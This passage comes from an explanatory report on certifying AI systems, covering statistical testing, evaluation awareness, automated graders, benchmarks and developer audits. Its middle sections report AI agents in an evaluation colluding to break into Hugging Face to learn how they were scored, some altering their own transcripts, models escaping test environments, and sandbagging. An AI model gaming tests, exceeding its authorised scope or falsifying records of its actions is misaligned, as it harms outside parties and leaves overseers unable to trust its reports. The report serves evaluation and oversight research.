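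The method assumes that the assessor knows the probe's accuracy. If the false alarm rate were 9%, the estimate would be about 0.8% instead of 2%. The method also assumes that the trigger is either on or off and that the assessor has a sample of real requests. Srivastava's formula for a sufficient sample is 18 ÷ (γ² × margin²) × ln(12 ÷ η), where γ is the probe's quality and η is the accepted chance of missing the margin. For this probe, the formula gives about 1.5 million real requests and as many test prompts to estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

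A less cautious calculation would give a smaller number. But an assessor who has real requests can also score the answers directly. By the same statistical inequality, about 18,400 answers would be enough for that margin. A probe is therefore most useful when scoring answers is expensive, or when the company wants a warning about a particular request.

### A different system from the one tested

The same model can cause different harm in different products. Singapore AISI gives the example of a made-up fact, which might be a false historical date in a general-purpose model and a nonexistent refund policy in a customer service chatbot. An agent with access to the payment system could issue the wrong refund, or falsely tell the customer that it had issued a refund.

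The guide therefore advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same filters, tools and services. The test should include any memory of earlier conversations. Any stand-in for a live tool should behave like the original. The risks to test include tools returning garbled results or failing altogether. For agents, the guide recommends comparing the agent's actions with its own account of them.

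The certifier of the chat assistant could start by listing everything the live website adds to the model and checking that the test copy has it too. Sending the same few hundred requests to both would then reveal unlisted differences. If their responses differ, testing the search tool and the output filter separately should help locate the cause.

Such differences can be small. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the user's email address in the text the model reads when the user logs in with an Anthropic account. It leaves the address out when a script runs it automatically, as a tester's script would. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues had to add the address back to find out whether it mattered, in *User awareness in frontier models*.

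### Models that respond to who is asking

In a study published with the AI research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested whether models behave differently for people they recognise. They gave Claude 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. Each identity came with an email address and a short note about the person's work. Claude then did about 100 items on each of four tasks, none of which depended on who the user was: predicting its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimating its chances of solving hard exam questions, grading answers, and handling borderline harmful requests.

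Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures than with the general public. Its estimate of its chances on the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower out of 10. These differences are small on average but were much larger for a few people. Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points with Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. On borderline requests, Claude gave substantive help to Askell 8.1 points more often than to the public, and to Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry, 13 points less often.

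Naming only an AI company had a weaker effect in the same direction, so models respond more to particular famous researchers than to laboratory staff in general. The effect extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. A repeat of the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, again found mostly safety researchers at the top of the list, but different ones.

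These results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that hadn't, including one in which the model had to spot cheating in transcripts. Rates of outright refusal were about the same for the famous AI figures as for the public, but the chat assistant's certificate is about usable help, which did vary. The certifier should therefore test from ordinary accounts as well as the laboratory's own. Zhong and colleagues have the opposite worry, that tests with invented names and companies would miss any behaviour that a model shows only towards real and powerful people.

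An automated judge found that Claude reasoned explicitly about the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials, and about being tested in only 1.5%. In the comparison across models, newer versions from almost every family made such remarks much less often, but the differences in behaviour remained.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment by the MATS training programme and the evaluation firm Apollo Research, models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and judged which came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best models were nearly as good at this as people, but that they tended to overestimate how likely a test was. A model that can tell tests from real use is a bigger problem for a certifier than one that suspects a test everywhere,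 because the latter will probably behave in use as it did in tests.

Some evidence suggests that current models can tell when they are being tested. Live in the Future, a technology blog, describes results from a method Anthropic uses to read its models' internal states. The method found signs of test awareness that the models did not put into words on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

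Models' awareness of being tested has also complicated developers' safety claims. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model on its release in 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to that awareness. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo later found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

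Developers may not be able to train evaluation awareness away easily. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment that removed every example containing evaluation awareness from an early stage of a short training run. Awareness still rose over the rest of the run. Hobbhahn also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reported that spoken awareness increased during training and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had trained the two models differently.

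OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lie outside the task. It says metagaming is harmless in itself, but that a model would need it to get round safeguards that rely on monitoring or training. OpenAI also warns that metagaming may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning.

An assessor needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested, and the evidence is mixed. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes an experiment on eight open-weight models, using four benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion. The researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning, or removed them, and measured the change in behaviour. Most effects were very small, though individual models shifted moderately on particular benchmarks. The researchers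 found a similar result when they compared reasoning that naturally contained such remarks with reasoning that didn't.

This is good evidence that a model's remark about being tested doesn't always make the result worthless. It is weaker evidence about awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and about more capable closed models. A model might also notice that somebody has edited its words. Many safety tests depend on inserting or altering messages, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models can detect these changes.

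The certifier can at least calculate how much awareness of being tested could affect the result. Suppose the chat assistant recognised 41.1% of the test requests as tests and never gave a recipe in response to those. An assistant exactly at the limit would then have a 17% chance of passing all 2,995 requests, instead of 5%. The certifier could correct for this by using about 5,085 requests. If the assistant recognised every test request, no number of requests would be enough.

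Searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" is not enough to establish whether it is aware of being evaluated. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish between a model's ability to tell evaluation from deployment and its propensity to do so. A model might rarely raise the question but answer it correctly when asked. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, from a short project at the same institute, uses models that researchers had trained to believe they should add a particular kind of annotation to their code during evaluations. Extra annotations therefore suggest awareness even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. The method works only on models trained this way, but researchers can use it to check tools for detecting awareness before relying on them.

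### The proposed remedies

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Souly and colleagues set their tests inside a simulated AI laboratory, with the model as a research assistant. However, a model may still notice details that the testers got wrong, and a better model may notice more. Recorded traffic also represents only the people who produced it, and OpenAI's engineers probably ask Codex for very different things from those the public would ask of a chat assistant. The traffic may also contain confidential material.

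Another way to check is to sample real use. For the assistant that fails after conversations about homework, it would take 149 real requests for recipes to have a 95% chance of including the trigger, whereas it would take 29,956 prompts from the test set. Releasing the assistant to a small share of users first would limit the damage, but this is still a poor way to test for a harm that must not happen even once.

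OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes a large-scale version of this, in which automated monitors check all external use of Astra that involves tools. But the company reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast adds that Astra is easier to monitor than Sol when monitors have access only to the model's actions. That suggests relying less on what the model writes about its reasons, although monitors that check only actions will often detect a harmful plan only after the model has started to carry it out.

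The third remedy, reading internal states, could reveal awareness that the model never mentions. It requires white-box access, which outside assessors often lack. Finding a signal of awareness also doesn't show that the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Live in the Future points out that, for the SWE-bench result, nobody had measured whether awareness affected Claude's performance. If a developer trained a model until the signal disappeared, the model might have stopped recognising tests, or it might still recognise them without the signal appearing.

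In an international statement of research priorities drawn up in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Tests of safeguards come closest to this today, because testers can assume that the model is hostile and fully aware of the test. No equivalent method exists for testing a model's ordinary inclinations, and a model can also underperform on tests of its abilities in order to appear safe.

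### The Hugging Face incident

Models don't always behave better when they are aware of being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were aware they were in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to pass it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. Some had impossible tasks, because the benchmark included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. These agents began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took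 part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early accounts, including Willison (2026), described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had not set up. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 already established on the message board joined it.

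The benchmark would have been unreliable evidence for a certifier. Failures on the impossible tasks showed nothing about ability, and any success might have been a joint effort, although the agents were supposed to be working alone. The transcripts weren't fully reliable, because about 7% of the roughly 1,300 that METR examined contained altered records of what an agent had done. The alterations METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. An assessor of capable agents therefore needs records that the agents can't access.

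The incident also revealed a propensity that a test of one agent on a solvable task would probably have missed. It emerged only under a combination of conditions, including impossible tasks, a way to communicate and many agents with the same problem, which a company could easily reproduce by accident in ordinary work. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Such incidents nevertheless made Anthropic less certain about its own models, and it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

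The evaluation endangered people who had no part in it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agents also misused computing space that a customer of Modal, another company, had left exposed. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. Evaluators often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, as OpenAI did here, so the version under test can be more dangerous than the one the public gets. They also want the test to resemble the real world, which is easiest if the model can reach some of it. Singapore AISI asks for both a faithful copy of the live system and enough isolation to protect other systems. If an agent has strong hacking skills, the evaluator may have to make the test less realistic and state in the certificate which conditions it left out.

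OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the incident to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This difference may well reflect better training, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects to the honeypot test in Astra's system card. In that test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut near some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. The critique argues that the set-up was contrived and easy to recognise, and notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the trials. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

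## Using automated tools to run and grade tests

To certify the chat assistant, somebody has to send it 2,995 requests and decide whether each answer contains a usable recipe. If the three chemists graded the answers, the company would have to pay them for about 300 hours of reading, and pay them again whenever it updated the assistant. Software can send the requests, and another AI model can grade the answers instead. This makes much larger tests affordable, but the certificate then also depends on how accurately that model grades.

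### Running a fixed test

The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs develop *Inspect*, an open-source framework for running evaluations. An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset lists the prompts, each with an ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets a response to each prompt by calling the model once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades each response by matching text or by asking a model to judge it.

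For the chat assistant, the dataset would contain the 2,995 requests and the chemists' definition of a usable recipe. The solver would have to call the live system, including its filter and web search. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, but the certifier would have to build this solver.

A testing tool's settings can affect the result. In the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial on grading security advice, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user chooses another grader. An example hacking test allows three attempts and 30 messages. With the score, the certifier should record these settings and the software version, such as the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026).

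### Benchmarks that award a grade

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and unqualified medical advice. Each language has about 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of grader models classifies each response as violating a written standard or not, and the share of violations determines the grade.

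| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has an absolute limit. The other grades compare a system with a reference that combines two of the safest small open-weight models. If the reference had a violation rate of 2%, a system graded Good could have a rate anywhere from 1% to 3%. If MLCommons later chose a safer reference, an unchanged system could get a lower grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade indicates that a system is low risk relative to accessible models, "not that it is risk free".

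The limit for Excellent happens to match the one in the chat assistant's certificate, but the certifier couldn't use the grade instead of a test. An overall rate below 0.1% could hide a much higher rate for chemical weapons. If MLCommons split the official prompts evenly, each hazard would get about 1,000, and finding no failures in that many would rule out only rates above about 0.3%. The prompts are also artificial, and each test is a single question and answer. The grades are more useful to a buyer comparing products. In the first published results, for example, Mistral Large got Fair by itself and Good with output moderation.

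### AI agents that invent scenarios

Petri is a tool that makes up conversations instead of working through a fixed list. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Anthropic had transferred development to Meridian Labs with the release of version 3.0. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit works:

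1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of the scenario. In one seed, a user at the start of a manic episode tries to get support for destructive plans.
2. An auditor model plans the scenario, writes the target model's background instructions, invents any tools it needs and sends the opening message.
3. The target replies, and the auditor responds with another message or a made-up tool result. This continues until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a limit.
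4. At any stage, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, citing particular messages.

In the example, the user wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. This kind of search could expose the assistant that gives out recipes only after a friendly conversation about chemistry homework.

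Petri's scores are harder to use in a certificate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed scenarios with two auditors and three judges, producing 1,086 scores per model. These scores all came from the same 181 scenarios, so they were not independent trials. Anthropic also warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour being tested. Adding 181 seeds that never provoked it would halve a model's average. A certifier could instead use Petri to discover a type of failure, then measure how often it happens in a sample of realistic requests.

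The judge also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor carried it out properly, and Meridian Labs recommends checking these scores first. To make the audits more realistic, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they missed the now less obvious opportunities to misbehave. A better score could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it didn't notice the chance to misbehave. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes a newer component that runs the target inside a real agent program, so the auditor no longer has to invent the instructions and tools.

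### Checking a grader before trusting it

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines treat an AI grader's verdicts as the truth or correct them only by rule of thumb. A better method is to have people label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compare the two. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process speech, gives the results for 500 answers:

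| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader agreed with people on 454 answers, or 90.8%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

People labeled 62.8% of the answers safe, and the grader labeled 54.8% safe. If their labels were unrelated, both would be "safe" for 34.4% of answers and both "unsafe" for 16.8%, so chance agreement is 51.2%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.81, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The correction matters most when harm is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that labels everything safe matches people's labels 99% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

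*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI graders with human labels. On one popular benchmark of chat answers, every grader's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on that benchmark and 20th on another, so a good record on one task is little reason to trust a grader on a different one. Two graders repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but tended to prefer whichever answer appeared in a particular position, a bias that running a grader twice would not reveal.

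Kappa also combines two errors that have different consequences. The SARSteer grader missed 3 of 186 harmful answers (1.6%) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%). The certifier needs both rates to work out what the grader will report:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a grader misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If the true harm rate is 1%, then 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the grader finds 80 of them, so the measured rate is 0.8%. Dividing by 0.8 recovers the true rate. Using this grader would raise the number of clean requests required for the chat assistant's certificate from 2,995 to 3,744.

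False alarms distort low rates much more. With the SARSteer grader's error rates, an assistant right at the certificate's limit of 0.1% would appear to have a harm rate of 13.8%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for both errors:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

They also calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the error rates. For a rare harm, though, reducing that uncertainty takes a lot of human labelling. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the certifier would need about 3,000 safe answers with no false alarms, as many answers as there are in the whole test.

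The chemists would save time by checking only the answers that the grader flags. False alarms would then add to their work without affecting the result. At a false alarm rate of 13.7%, the chemists would read about 410 answers, which would take 41 hours instead of 300. The certifier could estimate the grader's miss rate using recipes from the positive control, the version of the assistant without safeguards. If the grader catches 14 out of 14, its miss rate on such recipes is below 20% with 95% confidence. This check and the main test each have a 5% chance of error, so the certifier would have to make both stricter to keep the total at 5%.

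The labelled sample should match the certificate's exact criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI graders with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the consensus, measured by kappa, averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the grader and criterion. Graders also err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the fourth did the opposite.

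Even a large labelled sample can give the wrong error rates for a grader's work on a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 859 human-labelled responses, its grader missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. If those rates had applied to the benchmark itself, even a system that never gave a harmful response would have had a measured violation rate of 37.9%. But the average measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The false alarm rate must have been much lower on the benchmark than in the sample, so the sample's rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

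Maple and colleagues consider the grader stable enough for relative grades, partly because comparing each system with a reference should cancel some of the grader's errors that affect both. This works for misses but not for false alarms. Suppose the reference has a true rate of 1% and another system has a true rate of 4%, which should earn it a grade of Poor. A grader with 10% false alarms and no misses would measure these rates as 10.9% and 13.6%. The second system's rate would then appear to be only 1.25 times the reference's, and the system would be graded Good.

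### Errors that the grader shares with the system

Testing more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the grader shares with the system being tested. Suppose the chat assistant refuses any request it recognises as being about a toxic chemical, but gives a recipe when somebody uses an obscure trade name. A grader built on the same model, or on similar training data, may not recognise the name either. It could miss only 20% of the recipes in a labelled sample but nearly all of those the assistant actually gives. If the true harm rate were 1%, the measured rate would be close to zero, and testing another 10,000 requests would make the certifier more confident in that wrong figure.

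Using several graders helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three graders each miss 20% of recipes independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if 10% of the recipes are ones that no model recognises, a panel of any size will miss at least that 10%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites evidence that AI graders favour their own output. A certifier should therefore use graders from different developers, avoid having the assistant grade itself, and have chemists read some of the unusual answers that the graders passed.

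### Testing what developers claim

A benchmark tests what its writers chose to include, which may not be what a developer has claimed about its model. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues started from developers' claims instead. They identified 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 (51.8%) could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider could not reproduce. SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, had a relevant prompt for only 17 of the 29.

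The researchers then looked for counterexamples to claims that the models refuse harmful requests. They started with 97 SORRY-Bench prompts, over 95% of which the models had refused. They used software to reword the prompts, for example by substituting synonyms, adding or deleting adjectives, or changing the group of people the request named. After automatic checks on grammar and meaning, they sent 1,836 rewordings to both models. Three AI graders voted on each new response, and the researchers looked for cases where a refusal had turned into compliance.

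The graders flagged 312 such cases, but the researchers confirmed only 19. In most of the rest, either the rewording had changed the intent of the request or the model had not really complied. In a sample of 150 rewordings, 89% kept the original harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the flagged ones. This is to be expected, because a model is more likely to answer a request that the rewording has made harmless. Any automated search for failures will tend to find broken tests this way, so somebody needs to check the flagged failures rather than a random sample of the prompts.

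The 19 confirmed cases were about 0.6% of the rewordings of refused prompts, but they contradicted 6 of the 9 refusal claims that the benchmark covered. Some of these contradictions are debatable. For instance, the researchers counted a list of slurs that Claude wrote as a counterexample to a claim about its answers on a particular bias test. The number of failures could also be higher, because the researchers checked only the responses that the AI graders had flagged. For the other three claims, they reported finding no counterexample but did not treat the claims as verified.

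### Whether safety scores measure safety

A safety benchmark can mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found this for about half of the safety benchmarks it examined, so a developer could present gains in general ability as progress on safety. Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), more capable models tended to be less misaligned among the first 21 models, with a correlation of −0.45, but the correlation was close to zero among 19 newer models. The relationship seems to depend on the benchmark and the models tested.

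Safety is also more than one property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. Two of these, how strictly a model refuses requests and how truthful it is, had a correlation of only 0.01. Averaging all eight scores could therefore hide that a model with strict refusals is untruthful.

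Counting usable recipes more directly measures the harm that the chat assistant's certificate covers. But an assistant could pass because its model doesn't know enough chemistry. Its certificate would be accurate, but would give no reason to expect the assistant to pass again after the company switched to a more capable model.

### Public test sets that go stale

Publishing a test lets others check it, but also makes it likely to end up in training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three frontier models by hiding a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asking the models to guess it. They guessed correctly far more often on older public benchmarks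 than on newly written questions, which suggests they had seen the older benchmarks in training.

The classifiers that filter prompts can also become outdated. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one such classifier scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen examples. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the two tests could also have contained different kinds of prompt.

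A benchmark also becomes less useful when the best models all get similar scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had reached high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so choosing a recent one gives limited protection. On one jailbreak test in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Averaging results over three kinds of attack revealed differences among those 11.

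Keeping the prompts private helps, but a tester may reveal them by sending them to a company's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) demonstrates a way to avoid this, using AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a protected computing environment, and staff at AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers. The environment was in Google's own cloud, so an outsider would still need a reason to trust its security.

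### What automation leaves to people

Automation could make the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 testable, if the grader is good enough. A grader with a 13.7% false alarm rate would cut the chemists' reading from 30,000 hours to about 4,100, and one with a 1% rate would cut it to 300. The company could also repeat the test after every update. If the certifier also changed the grader, it should run the old and new graders on the same saved answers to tell whether a different result came from the assistant or the grader.

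People still have to decide which harms matter and how much. AILuminate's standard counts a response as a violation whether it explains how to make a weapon of mass destruction or only endorses making one, so two systems with the same violation rate could pose very different dangers. A grader can check whether an answer contains a recipe, but the certifier has to decide whether a recipe found in any university library should count.

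Judging realism is also hard to automate. Petri's judge can score a scenario for plausibility, but a clinician would be better placed to say whether somebody in a manic episode would write such messages. Experts don't always agree on such judgments either. When Moshood and colleagues decided which claims a refusal test could contradict, agreement among three researchers reached a kappa of only 0.46.

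A grader can also apply a criterion accurately when the criterion itself is wrong. Suppose the certifier defines a usable recipe as one that gives every quantity and temperature. Under that definition, the grader would pass an answer as safe if it left out one temperature, even if any chemist could guess the missing temperature. Sending more requests would not reveal the mistake, but showing a chemist a few of the passed answers might.

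## Auditing the developer as well as the system

An assessor has to audit the company as well as test the chat assistant. Sending the assistant more test requests won't show how well the company guards the model's weights, what its staff do with unreleased models, or who has the power to stop a release. The security of the weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the output filter.

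### What tests of a model leave out

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of audits for the companies that build the most capable models. They warn that an auditor can be right about the AI system they examined and still wrong about the company.

One reason to audit the developer is that it rarely has only one system. It may also have research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. If the company's engineers used a copy of the public product with no safeguards, the product's certificate would still be accurate, but the copy could be the bigger risk.

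The company might also change the system's settings after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that takes many small steps. A company may protect its public website well but leave its training computers exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

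Many of the facts an auditor needs are about the developer's decisions. For example, to judge OpenAI's decision to resume training after it first caught its agents coordinating exploits, an auditor would need to know what staff understood at the time, whether anybody argued for a longer pause, and who made the decision. Finding this out requires incident reports, meeting notes and interviews.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance along with its models. Hardware matters partly because a company that can't account for its chips may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would leave out broader changes, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely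 on AI.

### Certifying a product and certifying a management system

A company can get an AI certificate without an outside body measuring its model's harm rate. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, certifiers assess a company's AI management system, which includes its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, monitoring and procedures for correcting faults. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company states which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

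The chat assistant's product certificate gives a buyer reason to believe that version 4.1 meets a stated limit under stated conditions, but not that version 4.2 will. A management-system certificate gives the buyer reason to believe that the company has working procedures for finding and handling risks, and so will assess the risks of version 4.2 too. The buyer can't infer either version's harm rate from it, because the company could measure a rate of 1 in 100, record it, accept it under its own criteria and keep the certificate. International rules for certifiers forbid companies from putting a management-system mark on a product, because buyers might take it as certification of the product itself.

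Anthropic, for example, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the assessment firm Schellman in January 2025. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the company has since disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The standard requires a company to have a process for dealing with such failures, not to avoid them all, so these cases don't show that the certificate was wrong. But a buyer would be mistaken to treat it as a promise about Claude's behaviour.

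A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, which may cover only some of the company's products or offices.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would combine the two approaches. Auditors would check a company's claims about its systems and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusions. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because auditors could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

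| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Example conclusion | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents and written statements | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Already possible |
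| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' internals; samples of logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, looking for sandbagging, comparing policy with practice | The auditors reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
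| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computing power, reviewing major decisions as they happen | The auditors can see all major training runs, and no hidden run exceeded the agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, testing chips for tampering, rewards for whistleblowers | The company obeyed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

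At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. For the chat assistant, they would accept the company's word that the test copy matches the live website. They could find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but would probably miss those that take skill to draw out.

At AAL-2, auditors would independently check that the tested model is the one in use by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs. They could also catch a company that reports only its best results. But they would examine only a sample of the company's records, which can miss violations just as a sample of prompts can miss failures. If the company skipped its safety review for 1 in 20 internal releases, an auditor who checked 20 releases at random would have a 36% chance of finding none of the skipped reviews. The auditor would have to check 59 releases to reduce that chance to 5%. This calculation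 wouldn't apply if the company chose which records to hand over.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. The auditors can look at anything, and they compare the company's computing power with its declared training runs to check for unreported use. A company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. AAL-4 is for situations where even that risk is unacceptable, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part, and inspectors would destroy some of the chips to look for tampering.

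Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The estimated dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment starting soon, and they look optimistic for methods that the proposal describes as very difficult and currently infeasible. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organizations assess AI systems or other products and could get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

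### Independence and access

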